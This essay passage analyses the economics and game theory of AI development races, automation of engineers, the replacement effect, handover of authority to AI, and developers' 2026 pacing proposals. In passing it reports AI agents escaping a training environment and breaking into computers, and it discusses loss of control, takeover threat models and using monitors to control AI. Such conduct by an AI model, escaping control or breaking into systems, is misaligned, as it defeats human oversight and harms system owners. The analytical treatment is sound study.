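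Owning shares gives employees more reason to tolerate automation than to work hard at it themselves. The early employee's $10 million gain comes from the work of the whole company. If she is one of 500 equal contributors, her own work accounts for about $20,000 of that gain, and she would receive nearly all of it even if she did none of the automating, as long as she kept her job. Her salary and her position among her colleagues give her a stronger reason to take part than her shares do.

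### The hope of better work

Some of Anthropic's engineers expected to manage AI rather than be replaced by it. One foresaw "taking accountability for the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes". Another compared the change to the arrival of programming languages that handle low-level details automatically, and preferred to think about what the code made possible. A colleague made a similar comparison but noted that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of how computers handle memory as a result. On average, respondents said they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the tasks they did with Claude. Engineers who automate their dullest tasks first may be happier each time, until only the interesting tasks are left to automate.

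The number of better jobs depends on how much extra work the company finds to do. If AI lets each engineer do the work of five, a company that wants five times as much software still needs all its engineers, while one that wants twice as much needs only 40% of them. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would never have happened without it, which is some evidence of extra demand. This work included tools that would have been nice to have but weren't worth a person's time. Some of it was very useful, such as the more than 800 fixes Claude made in April 2026, which cut one kind of error to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge thought that job would have taken a person four years.

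Junior engineers have less reason for optimism, because they would normally learn judgment by doing the work that Claude now does. A senior engineer told Anthropic that it took years of programming "the hard way" to learn to tell a good answer from a bad one. Each company saves money by training fewer beginners and hiring experienced people from elsewhere, but if they all do this, there will eventually be nobody experienced to hire.

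### When firms automate more than is good for them

*The AI Layoff Trap*, an economics paper from 2026, applies similar reasoning to whole firms. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings on wages. But workers are also customers, and when they lose their income, every firm that sells to them loses some business. Each firm therefore automates too much, even if its managers understand this.

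In a simple example, ten equal firms share a market, and each can save $20,000 a year by replacing one worker. Each replaced worker then spends $30,000 a year less, which reduces every firm's profit by $3,000. A firm that replaces one worker gains $17,000 overall, but if all ten do so, each saves $20,000 and loses $30,000. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss it causes. A single firm serving the whole market would lose the full $30,000, so it would keep the worker.

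The paper recommends a tax on automation. In this example, a tax of $27,000 per replaced worker would make each firm pay for the harm it causes the other nine. According to the paper, giving workers shares doesn't solve the problem. If dividends allowed the displaced worker to spend $5,000 more, the ten firms together would lose $25,000 instead of $30,000. But the firm that replaced the worker would lose only $2,500 instead of $3,000, so it would have slightly more reason to automate.

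The argument holds only if displaced workers don't quickly find jobs that pay as well and nobody else makes up for their lost spending. Cheaper products could leave other customers with more money to spend, and the firms' owners could spend or invest their higher profits. If either effect were large enough, firms as a group would gain from automating.

The model also fits AI developers' customers better than the developers. Anthropic sells to businesses, and its own engineers buy a negligible share of what it sells, so laying them off would hardly affect its revenue. It would suffer if its customers laid off so many people that the whole economy shrank, but no single developer could prevent that by holding back.

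### Losing professional standing

Good programmers and mathematicians also enjoy the respect of people who know how hard their work is, and company shares can't replace that. One Anthropic engineer who had been programming for 25 years said that feeling competent at it was "a core part of my professional satisfaction". Senior engineers noticed that juniors asked them fewer questions. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that some OpenAI teams stopped holding sessions where experts answered colleagues' questions, because agents now answer them. An Anthropic employee described the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other as a "gift economy". Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favour, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

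As with jobs, a person can gain standing by using AI even while AI makes the whole profession's skills less impressive. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the work until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge will be famous for a result that many mathematicians had spent their careers hoping to reach. Anyone else with the same ambition now has a reason to hurry, because only one proof of each famous problem can be the first, and AI may soon find those proofs without a person guiding it.

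People already disagree about how to divide credit between an AI and the person who guides it. Anthropic lists Claude as an author of its mathematical papers, while OpenAI signs its papers as a company, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people.

Two months before the proof, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems to test their models. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accepted that AI could solve major problems but argued that solutions had only ever been a stand-in for the real goal, understanding. This position suits people whose standing depends on understanding mathematics, but Alpöge's proof illustrates their point.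 It first appeared as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. A version of 76,000 lines followed five days later. Reading it at the same speed would take less than three days, but understanding why each line is there would be much harder.

Engineers can lose understanding in the same way. One Anthropic employee said of the days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A mathematician can rely on a correct proof without understanding it, but an engineer who doesn't understand Claude's code may be responsible for deciding whether it is safe to run.

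## Companies and leaders who may lose what they win

Companies can displace themselves as well as their employees. When a company brings out a better product, many of the buyers would otherwise have bought its old one. Economists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether this makes established companies slower to invent than newcomers.

### Old profits and new inventions

In "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the monopolist already has profits to lose. Economists call this the *replacement effect*. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly" (1982) that a monopolist can still have the stronger reason to invent something if a newcomer is about to.

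Suppose one company makes all of a country's lamps and earns $10 million a year. If it invented a better lamp, it would earn $12 million. If a newcomer invented the lamp instead, the newcomer would earn $6 million and the old company's profit would fall to $4 million.

| Who invents the lamp | Profit with the invention | Profit without it | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old company, with no rival in sight | $12 million | $10 million | $2 million |
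| Newcomer | $6 million | None | $6 million |
| Old company, if the newcomer would otherwise invent it | $12 million | $4 million | $8 million |

If no rival were close to developing the lamp, the old company wouldn't spend $3 million a year on developing it, although a newcomer would. Once a newcomer gets close, the old company has more reason to spend the money than anyone else. It can earn $12 million as the only seller, while two competing companies would undercut each other and earn only $10 million in total.

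Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends the most is certain to get the invention. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the established company tries less hard than the newcomer if luck helps decide who comes first and the invention would wipe out the old product. The established company has less reason to hurry because it keeps earning profits from the old product until someone succeeds.

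Google was an established company with a search business that chatbots could hurt. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. By 2021 they had built LaMDA, a chatbot so fluent that one of Google's engineers later claimed it was conscious. Google still hadn't released it widely when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2022, Google took in about $162 billion from search, more than half its revenue, mostly by showing ads beside lists of links. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for ads. It also cost more to run. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

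Google's caution didn't last long once ChatGPT gave it a serious rival, as Gilbert and Newbery would predict. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red", and within four months of ChatGPT's launch the company had opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. Google's executives had also told their staff that they were waiting because false answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. This is partly the replacement effect again, because a newcomer has no established reputation to lose.

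Google's search revenue rose to about $198 billion in 2024, after the company had begun putting AI-written answers above its links, despite fears that those answers would reduce it. Replacing its own product may have cost Google less than letting another company replace it.

OpenAI and Anthropic had no existing profits to protect when they started, but they do now, and each new model takes customers from the one before. Without competitors, Anthropic could have kept selling Claude Fable 5.1 for another year and saved the cost of training a successor. This replacement effect would slow AI development if one company did all of it. Competition removes this reason to wait, even if nobody in the industry is reckless.

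### How a winner could lose the prize

The company that wins an AI race might not keep what it won, because rivals could copy its AI, a government could take charge of it, or the AI could escape the company's control.

Rivals have kept leads short so far by copying, mostly legally, but theft could be faster. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called *weights*, and anyone who steals it gets the model without paying to train it. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level scale of security on which AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3. Only a company at the top level could keep out a determined and well-funded state, and no company could reach that level through a few months of quick repairs. A thief would still need chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it.

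Better security wouldn't necessarily protect a country's lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a dilemma for a country that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage. If foreign spies can steal its research, its rivals will keep up. If they can't, a rival that expects to be at the country's mercy has a reason to attack the country's data centres before the work is finished. Tighter security would also put off some of the best researchers, who won't want to work under constant surveillance.

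A company also has to worry about its own government. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it didn't create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

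Anthropic lost only 19 days of sales from two models and kept the models themselves. But the government acted without a new law, and against AI that nobody thought could defeat an army. It would have a much stronger reason to intervene if a company were about to build AI that could. As Katzke and Futerman point out, an AI that gave the United States an overwhelming advantage over other countries would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over the rest of the United States. A founder who hopes for such power has to assume that the president and the armed forces won't notice or won't object.

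The scientists who built the atomic bomb kept little influence over its use. Leo Szilard helped persuade the US government to begin the work. In July 1945, he and about seventy colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan first refused public terms of surrender. The petition never reached President Truman, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima three weeks after they signed it.

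In the two-developer game, the catastrophe cost D already covers a disaster caused by an AI that escapes its developer's control. A founder could also lose control without any such disaster, and *Against racing to AGI* includes this among its catastrophic risks. Each AI does what its users ask, but competing organisations hand over more and more of their decisions to AI until people no longer steer any of the organisations. For example, a founder who holds most of the votes in a company might ask an AI which model to train next. If the AI was usually right, the founder would overrule it less often, partly because rivals that trusted their AI were pulling ahead. After a few years, the founder would still have the votes and the shares but would be approving the AI's decisions without anyone at the company being able to judge them.

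An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thinks this already happens. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), roon writes that organisations, whatever their original goal, "converge to bringing it about faster and giving more of oneself to it", where "it" means the future of machines.

How much founders have to fear depends on what they wanted. They would mostly lose money to copying and power to a government takeover, but they would keep the credit for having been first. J. Robert Oppenheimer never owned the atomic bomb or decided where it was dropped, but he is still the person most people associate with it.

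### Racing for half a prize

In the original two-developer game, with D at 80, each developer does best by going fast, although both would be better off if both went slow. Now suppose the winner expects to keep only half of the prize of 100, and the other half goes to neither developer. A developer that goes fast against a slow rival still has a 75% chance of avoiding disaster and, if it does, a 90% chance of winning, but winning is now worth 50. Its expected winnings are 33.75, and subtracting 20 for the 25% chance of losing 80 leaves 13.75.

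| Choices | Expected value if the winner keeps everything | Expected value if the winner keeps half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both go slow | 43.5 | 19.75 |
| It goes fast, its rival goes slow | 47.5 | 13.75 |
| It goes slow, its rival goes fast | −12.5 | −16.25 |
| Both go fast | −2 | −17 |

Going slow is now the better choice for each developer whatever its rival does, because rushing adds as much danger as before but a higher chance of winning is worth only half as much. The developers have become no kinder or more frightened, and they don't need promises from each other.

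Expecting to lose less than half of the prize can be enough to change the developers' choices. If the winner keeps more than 80% of the prize, the developers are in a race trap. If the winner keeps between about 53% and 80%, they are in a trust dilemma, and if the winner keeps less than that, going slow is always best.

Much of the case for racing rests on developers expecting to keep what they win, and they could be wrong about that. Suppose two developers each expect to keep everything if they win, but the winner will really keep only half. Both go fast, expecting to lose 2 each. Their true expected loss is 17 each, whereas if both had gone slow, each would have had an expected gain of 19.75. This is *misjudged self-interest*, or acting against one's own interest because of a false belief, even though both developers judged the chance of disaster correctly.

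A developer has less reason to race if it expects a rival to copy its AI and take a share of the prize than if it expects its government to take the same share. When a rival takes the share, the developer that comes second also has something to protect. A rival's share of 17.5% is enough to make going slow always better, while a government would have to take about 47% to have the same effect.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two countries. Each country either pauses work on superintelligence or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage over the loser, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to be stable.

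Competing countries can also be unequal, and they then face a situation that two equal developers never do. The leader is likely to win even at a careful pace, so it pauses. The laggard can hope to win only by cutting corners while the leader is being careful, so it races. To slow down, the laggard would also have to doubt that it could keep the prize, and a company that is behind may worry less about what happens after a victory.

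The kept-prize game treats losing as worth nothing, but a developer might think losing would be much worse than that, for example if it expected the winner to dominate everybody else. Suppose winning is worth 50 and losing is worth −50. Against a slow rival, going fast is then worth 10 and going slow is worth −4. Against a fast rival, going fast is worth −32 and going slow is worth −50. The race trap returns, even though the winner still keeps only half of the original prize. Someone trying to talk a developer out of racing would therefore have to address its fear of losing as well as its hope of winning.

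### The case that racing defeats itself

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They write mainly about countries and begin with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, using numbers that only rank the outcomes. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

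They change two of these values. They lower the value of both racing from 2 to 1, because a race brings several separate dangers, including nuclear war and the misuse of AI that works exactly as intended. This change alone makes a race more regrettable but gives neither side a reason to stay out, since racing alone (4) still beats mutual restraint (3). Then they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not get a lasting advantage. Only this second change removes the gain from being the first to race, so their case depends on the same belief as the kept-prize game.

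Their argument about safety research applies especially well to companies. Much of that research consists of tests for whether an AI has become too dangerous to keep developing, and a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little from them. Racing also shortens the time available for study. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. That lost time also reduces the developer's own chance of surviving its invention.

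Even with the changed numbers, a side that is certain its rival will race does better by racing too, since 1 is more than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what that side should do. They reply that nobody can be so certain, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They also wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, citing modest government spending and the movement of researchers between companies and countries. In late 2026 that claim is harder to make about companies, though it may still hold for governments.

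Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs behind calls for the United States to race are reasons not to race. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would let one country overpower all the others. That would require AI to improve too quickly for anyone else to keep up, which is also when its makers would find it hardest to control. If they lost control, they would face something stronger than their own armed forces. If they kept it, a handful of people would hold more power than a democracy can easily restrain, so a country that raced to defend democracy could lose its own even if it won the race.

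This argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden, total victory. Someone who expects large but gradual gains from AI can reject it, but if gains are gradual, coming second is not so bad and there is less reason to hurry.

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a country might build superintelligence anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers that outcome just as bad, so it builds. An agreement with reliable inspections would reverse the decision if it reduced the 20% to 5%. A company in the same position can't inspect its rivals or punish them for cheating, so it may be acting sensibly, and only governments can change the situation.

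Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the winner would keep nothing, whichever company or country it was. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers can't choose exactly what an AI will want, because they train it instead of designing each part. A superintelligence would probably want things that don't require living people, and it would be able to get them. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but here the first failure would kill them.

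If the winner kept none of the prize in the two-developer game, each developer would expect to lose 4 if both went slow, 20 if only one went fast and 32 if both did. Each developer's best option would be to persuade the other to shut down with it. Developers who believed Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore have no reason to race and almost no reason to stay in business.

The weak point of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is its near-certainty. The surveys of AI researchers found that most experts think a catastrophe is possible but unlikely. The main disagreement is about whether methods that work on today's AI will still work once an AI is powerful enough to resist correction. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes that people could use monitoring and well-behaved AI to control badly behaved AI, according to Mowshowitz. But Barak also thinks that people will quickly lose control on the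 present path, so some people who are less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares still share their worry.

### Why a self-interested developer might still race

A founder who builds AI that kills everyone dies too, along with friends and family, so founders have more reason to be careful than most people whose work endangers others. This is a serious reply to the claim that developers are acting against their own interests. If they keep building, perhaps they sincerely think the risk is low, or that the benefits are large enough to justify it. Their critics may just disagree with them about the facts, or about what a good future is worth.

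The hope of a longer life could justify taking large risks. A founder of 60 might expect to live another 25 years. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone soon and a 30% chance of giving the founder another 50 healthy years, the founder stands to lose an average of 2.5 years and gain an average of 15.

But this explains why the founder wants somebody to build AI, not why the founder should hurry. Suppose a two-year delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. A healthy 60-year-old has about a 1% chance of dying each year, or roughly 2% over the delay, which is less than the five-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. A founder in that position who cared only about staying alive would wait, though one who was 85 or seriously ill might not.

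A founder's fear for their own life also doesn't reflect the harm to everyone else, and it does little to restrain them if rivals would create nearly the same danger anyway.

A second reply is that developers can collect much of the reward early. Yudkowsky himself has compared AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. A climber can have been right to expect money from every rung so far. AI companies earn billions of dollars from models that are nowhere near superintelligence, and their shareholders can sell long before anyone learns whether the winner keeps control.

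Early income can easily restart the race in the two-developer game. When the winner keeps half of the prize, going slow is better by 6 against a slow rival and by only 0.75 against a fast one. If going fast also brought in more than 6 that a developer would keep whatever happened later, both developers would go fast again. So an employee or investor who plans to sell next year may not be misjudging anything. If anyone is making a mistake, it is those who intend to keep their stakes to the end, most clearly founders who have arranged to keep their votes indefinitely.

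### People who accept being replaced

Some people wouldn't count replacement by AI as a loss, because they compare it to parents having children who become richer and cleverer than they are. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants and would eventually go their own way while people faded out like elderly parents.

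Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a machine by rewarding it), made a similar case in a 2023 talk on "AI succession". He has since argued that nobody governs the world as a whole, so nobody can stop AI research everywhere. In his view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He concludes that people should prepare for this and welcome it.

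Sutton's four steps, if they are right, show only that succession will happen at some point. His case that it will be good is a separate argument, based on seeing AI as our offspring and as the next stage in the history of the universe. A person could accept all four steps and still want to delay succession for several centuries.

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. Elon Musk testified that Page called him a "speciesist", and the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party in California, also remembered the word. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark wrote that Page said digital life was the natural next step in the development of the universe, while Musk kept asking how Page could be sure it wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Both accounts come from people who disagreed with Page.

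Musk seems to have moved closer to Page since then. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes his remark that it would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" if superintelligence reached other stars. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. But Musk may be hedging, because he has also backed technology to connect people's brains to computers so that they can keep up with AI.

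Teslo, a writer who had recently moved to San Francisco, found that few people there welcome human extinction. Many more accept what they call *handover*, in which people survive but let a superintelligence direct the future. Some prefer this outcome, such as the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were first convinced that it shared their values. Others are resigned to it. A person who builds AI at a large developer told Teslo that handover was "not my preferred outcome", but saw no alternative once superintelligence exists.

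Handing authority to AI became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios article, Mills (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills's sources were unnamed people who knew about the company's internal discussions. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In the article, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

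Amodei rejected the story the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI drive a car or design a cancer drug by itself (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently.

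People who follow Amodei closely disagree about whether to believe his denial. Mowshowitz thinks it matches what Amodei has always said in public. Mills mentioned a slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which Mowshowitz traces to a 2023 presentation that probably wasn't Amodei's work. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that he supports handover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that the denial didn't address the earlier remarks.

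Most of those remarks fit Amodei's distinction, since an AI that chooses a patient's treatment isn't governing anyone. The hardest to fit is from a 2024 essay, where he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in people. That is close to what governments do, but he offered it as one possibility among several and said the AI could derive its judgments from human values.

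Nobody has properly measured how common acceptance of handover is inside AI companies. According to Williams, Teslo has estimated that 30–40% of people who work on AI safety support it and that the share is higher inside the companies, but this is one person's impression. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though OpenAI benefits if the public associates that view with Anthropic. Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, has publicly rejected the view.

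Ball also told Mills that some, but not all, of the people who expect AI to take charge think this would be good. At Harvard in October he described a "silent consensus" that exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). An anonymous survey of developers' employees could separate the two groups by asking what they expect to happen and then what they would choose. The answers to the first question alone might make handover look far more popular than it is.

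*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,000 Americans, in which 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The questions described futures that developers consider successful, so respondents were rejecting more than catastrophe.

People who sincerely want AI to take over wouldn't be making a mistake by losing control to it, but they still have no reason to race. Those who would welcome any intelligent successor can let a rival build it. Anyone who would hand over control only to an AI with good values needs time to check its values. They would have to hurry only if they trusted their own company's AI and feared everyone else's, which is the counterfactual argument again.

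People who are merely resigned to handover expect to lose something. According to Mowshowitz, Teslo told the New York Times that some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

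## What developers' calls for shared limits show about their motives

Between July and November 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI publicly asked governments to help slow them down. We can judge their motives by comparing what they asked for with what they did in the meantime.

### Five months of proposals

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has gathered signatures from 1,386 employees of frontier developers since July. *Pacing* means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. The signatories want the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sutskever added that pacing would work only internationally, and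 that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

On 12 September Amodei went further. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed that every frontier developer admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree to limit how fast they develop AI, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction, according to VandeHei and Allen's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

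On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this. None of these steps limits the speed of AI development, and the companies were already taking some of them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The same day, he promised never to stifle AI's growth.

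By October, people at an AI conference in Berkeley were discussing a different kind of limit, on how intelligent a model may become, according to Newton's *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026). OpenAI adopted the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo in which Altman and Brockman proposed a series of ceilings on AI's ability relative to people's. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each ceiling. They suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next is, on average, equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely options.

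Amodei published his second essay the same day, with an outline for a law. The law would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. It would also let the government block the training or release of a model.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | What it asks for | What binds anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
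| July | Employees' statement | Tools for slowing AI later | Nothing |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Evaluators, then agreed limits | Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators |
| 29 September | White House accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | The companies' word |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | A law that includes speed limits | Anthropic's own voluntary steps |
| 30 November | OpenAI's memo | Shared ceilings on ability | Nothing |

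Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the essay met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement as of 2 December.

### Four possible motives

A developer might call for shared limits because it is trapped in a race and wants a way out, or because it is ahead and wants to keep its lead. It might expect regulation and hope to get a mild version. Or it might simply want attention, since calling for limits suggests that its product is powerful enough to frighten its own makers. Each motive should lead a developer to ask for different rules and to behave differently before those rules exist.

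| Motive | Rules the developer would request | Its conduct before any law |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping a race | Enforceable limits that bind it as well as its rivals | Short delays alone, longer ones only if rivals match them |
| Protecting a lead | Limits that keep rivals behind, or costs that small companies can't afford | No delay that lets a rival catch up |
| Avoiding harsher rules | Voluntary promises, or a mild law that overrides stricter ones | Visible safety measures when lawmakers are about to act |
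| Publicity | Vague rules | Nothing expensive |

Amodei's proposed law fits the wish to escape a race, because it would bind Anthropic too, and he argues that only a law can make every company comply. It also doesn't seem designed to shield Anthropic from regulation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, and that a company that obeyed the law should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. A company that mainly feared regulation would want federal law to override stricter state laws and to protect companies that comply from liability.

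A developer might still prefer to help write a law it couldn't prevent. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which could revive stalled legislation, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But Amodei made his first proposal before the November elections, when Trump and the Republicans in Congress were resisting regulation. He had also publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states from passing AI laws.

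The White House accord is a better example of companies avoiding harsher rules. They promised little that was new, and the government could point to the accord instead of passing a law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The companies may have signed for different reasons, and refusing a president's invitation would have had its own drawbacks.

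OpenAI's memo is the easiest to dismiss as publicity. According to Constantin, it doesn't specify where the first ceiling should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that cheated. It came out on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. OpenAI made a similar request in 2023, writing in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but has since opposed some regulations. An early proposal can be vague, though, because the company making it wants others to help settle the details. Altman and Brockman did say that the first ceiling should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

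A limit can protect a developer's lead or erase it, depending on its design. Suppose a leading developer reaches some level of ability in January and its rival reaches it in March. If a law delays both by two months, the rival stays two months behind. If the law instead stops everyone from going beyond that level until June, the rival catches up in March. Amodei's waiting period works like the delay. OpenAI's ceilings work more like the hold until June, unless the leader can prove that its safeguards are adequate before the rival catches up.

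It was also unclear which company had a lead to protect. Anthropic had more revenue, but Amodei made his September proposal nine days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which then had the highest score on Epoch's index. By the time of the November proposals, the two companies' best models were roughly level. Developers that are behind can also have a selfish reason to support a slowdown, because it may give them time to catch up. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and he launched xAI the same year.

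### What the pauses and delays cost

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment and reached the internet (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Late that month, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

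Outsiders can't easily see what OpenAI lost by pausing. It gained about five points on Epoch's index between GPT-6 Astra's release and 17 November, compared with the three or so a developer would gain at the usual rate of 14 points a year. The company may have trained much of GPT-6.2 Astra before the pause, so the loss could appear in later models. But OpenAI stayed at the frontier in 2026 despite the pause.

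OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to what its rivals might do. Its agents had broken into other people's computers, so it risked lawsuits if it carried on as before. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. The pause shows that OpenAI would stop after an accident, which is easier than stopping to prevent one.

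Altman said OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic's share sales two months later raised about $119.5 billion, which suggests roughly how much money OpenAI was putting off raising. But in September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A private sale also spared it from publishing a prospectus soon after the break-ins. Delaying the offering may have relieved some pressure from shareholders, but it didn't by itself slow OpenAI's research.

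Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because no accident forced it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. It delayed the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and limited its staff's use of one model until it had tested that model further.

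The lost time matters more than these employees' salaries. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that salary, 100 people would cost $40 million a year, while Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone. Six weeks of progress at the usual rate is about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, and six weeks is five times as long as Anthropic held its lead in November.

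By a rough calculation, the delay could cost Anthropic about 16% of its revenue each quarter, or $2.7 billion based on third-quarter revenue. This assumes that revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate of 45% but reaches every level six weeks late. The actual loss is probably lower, because Anthropic can still sell its current models, including to new customers. It is also continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay". But the loss could be higher if customers left for a better model and never came back.

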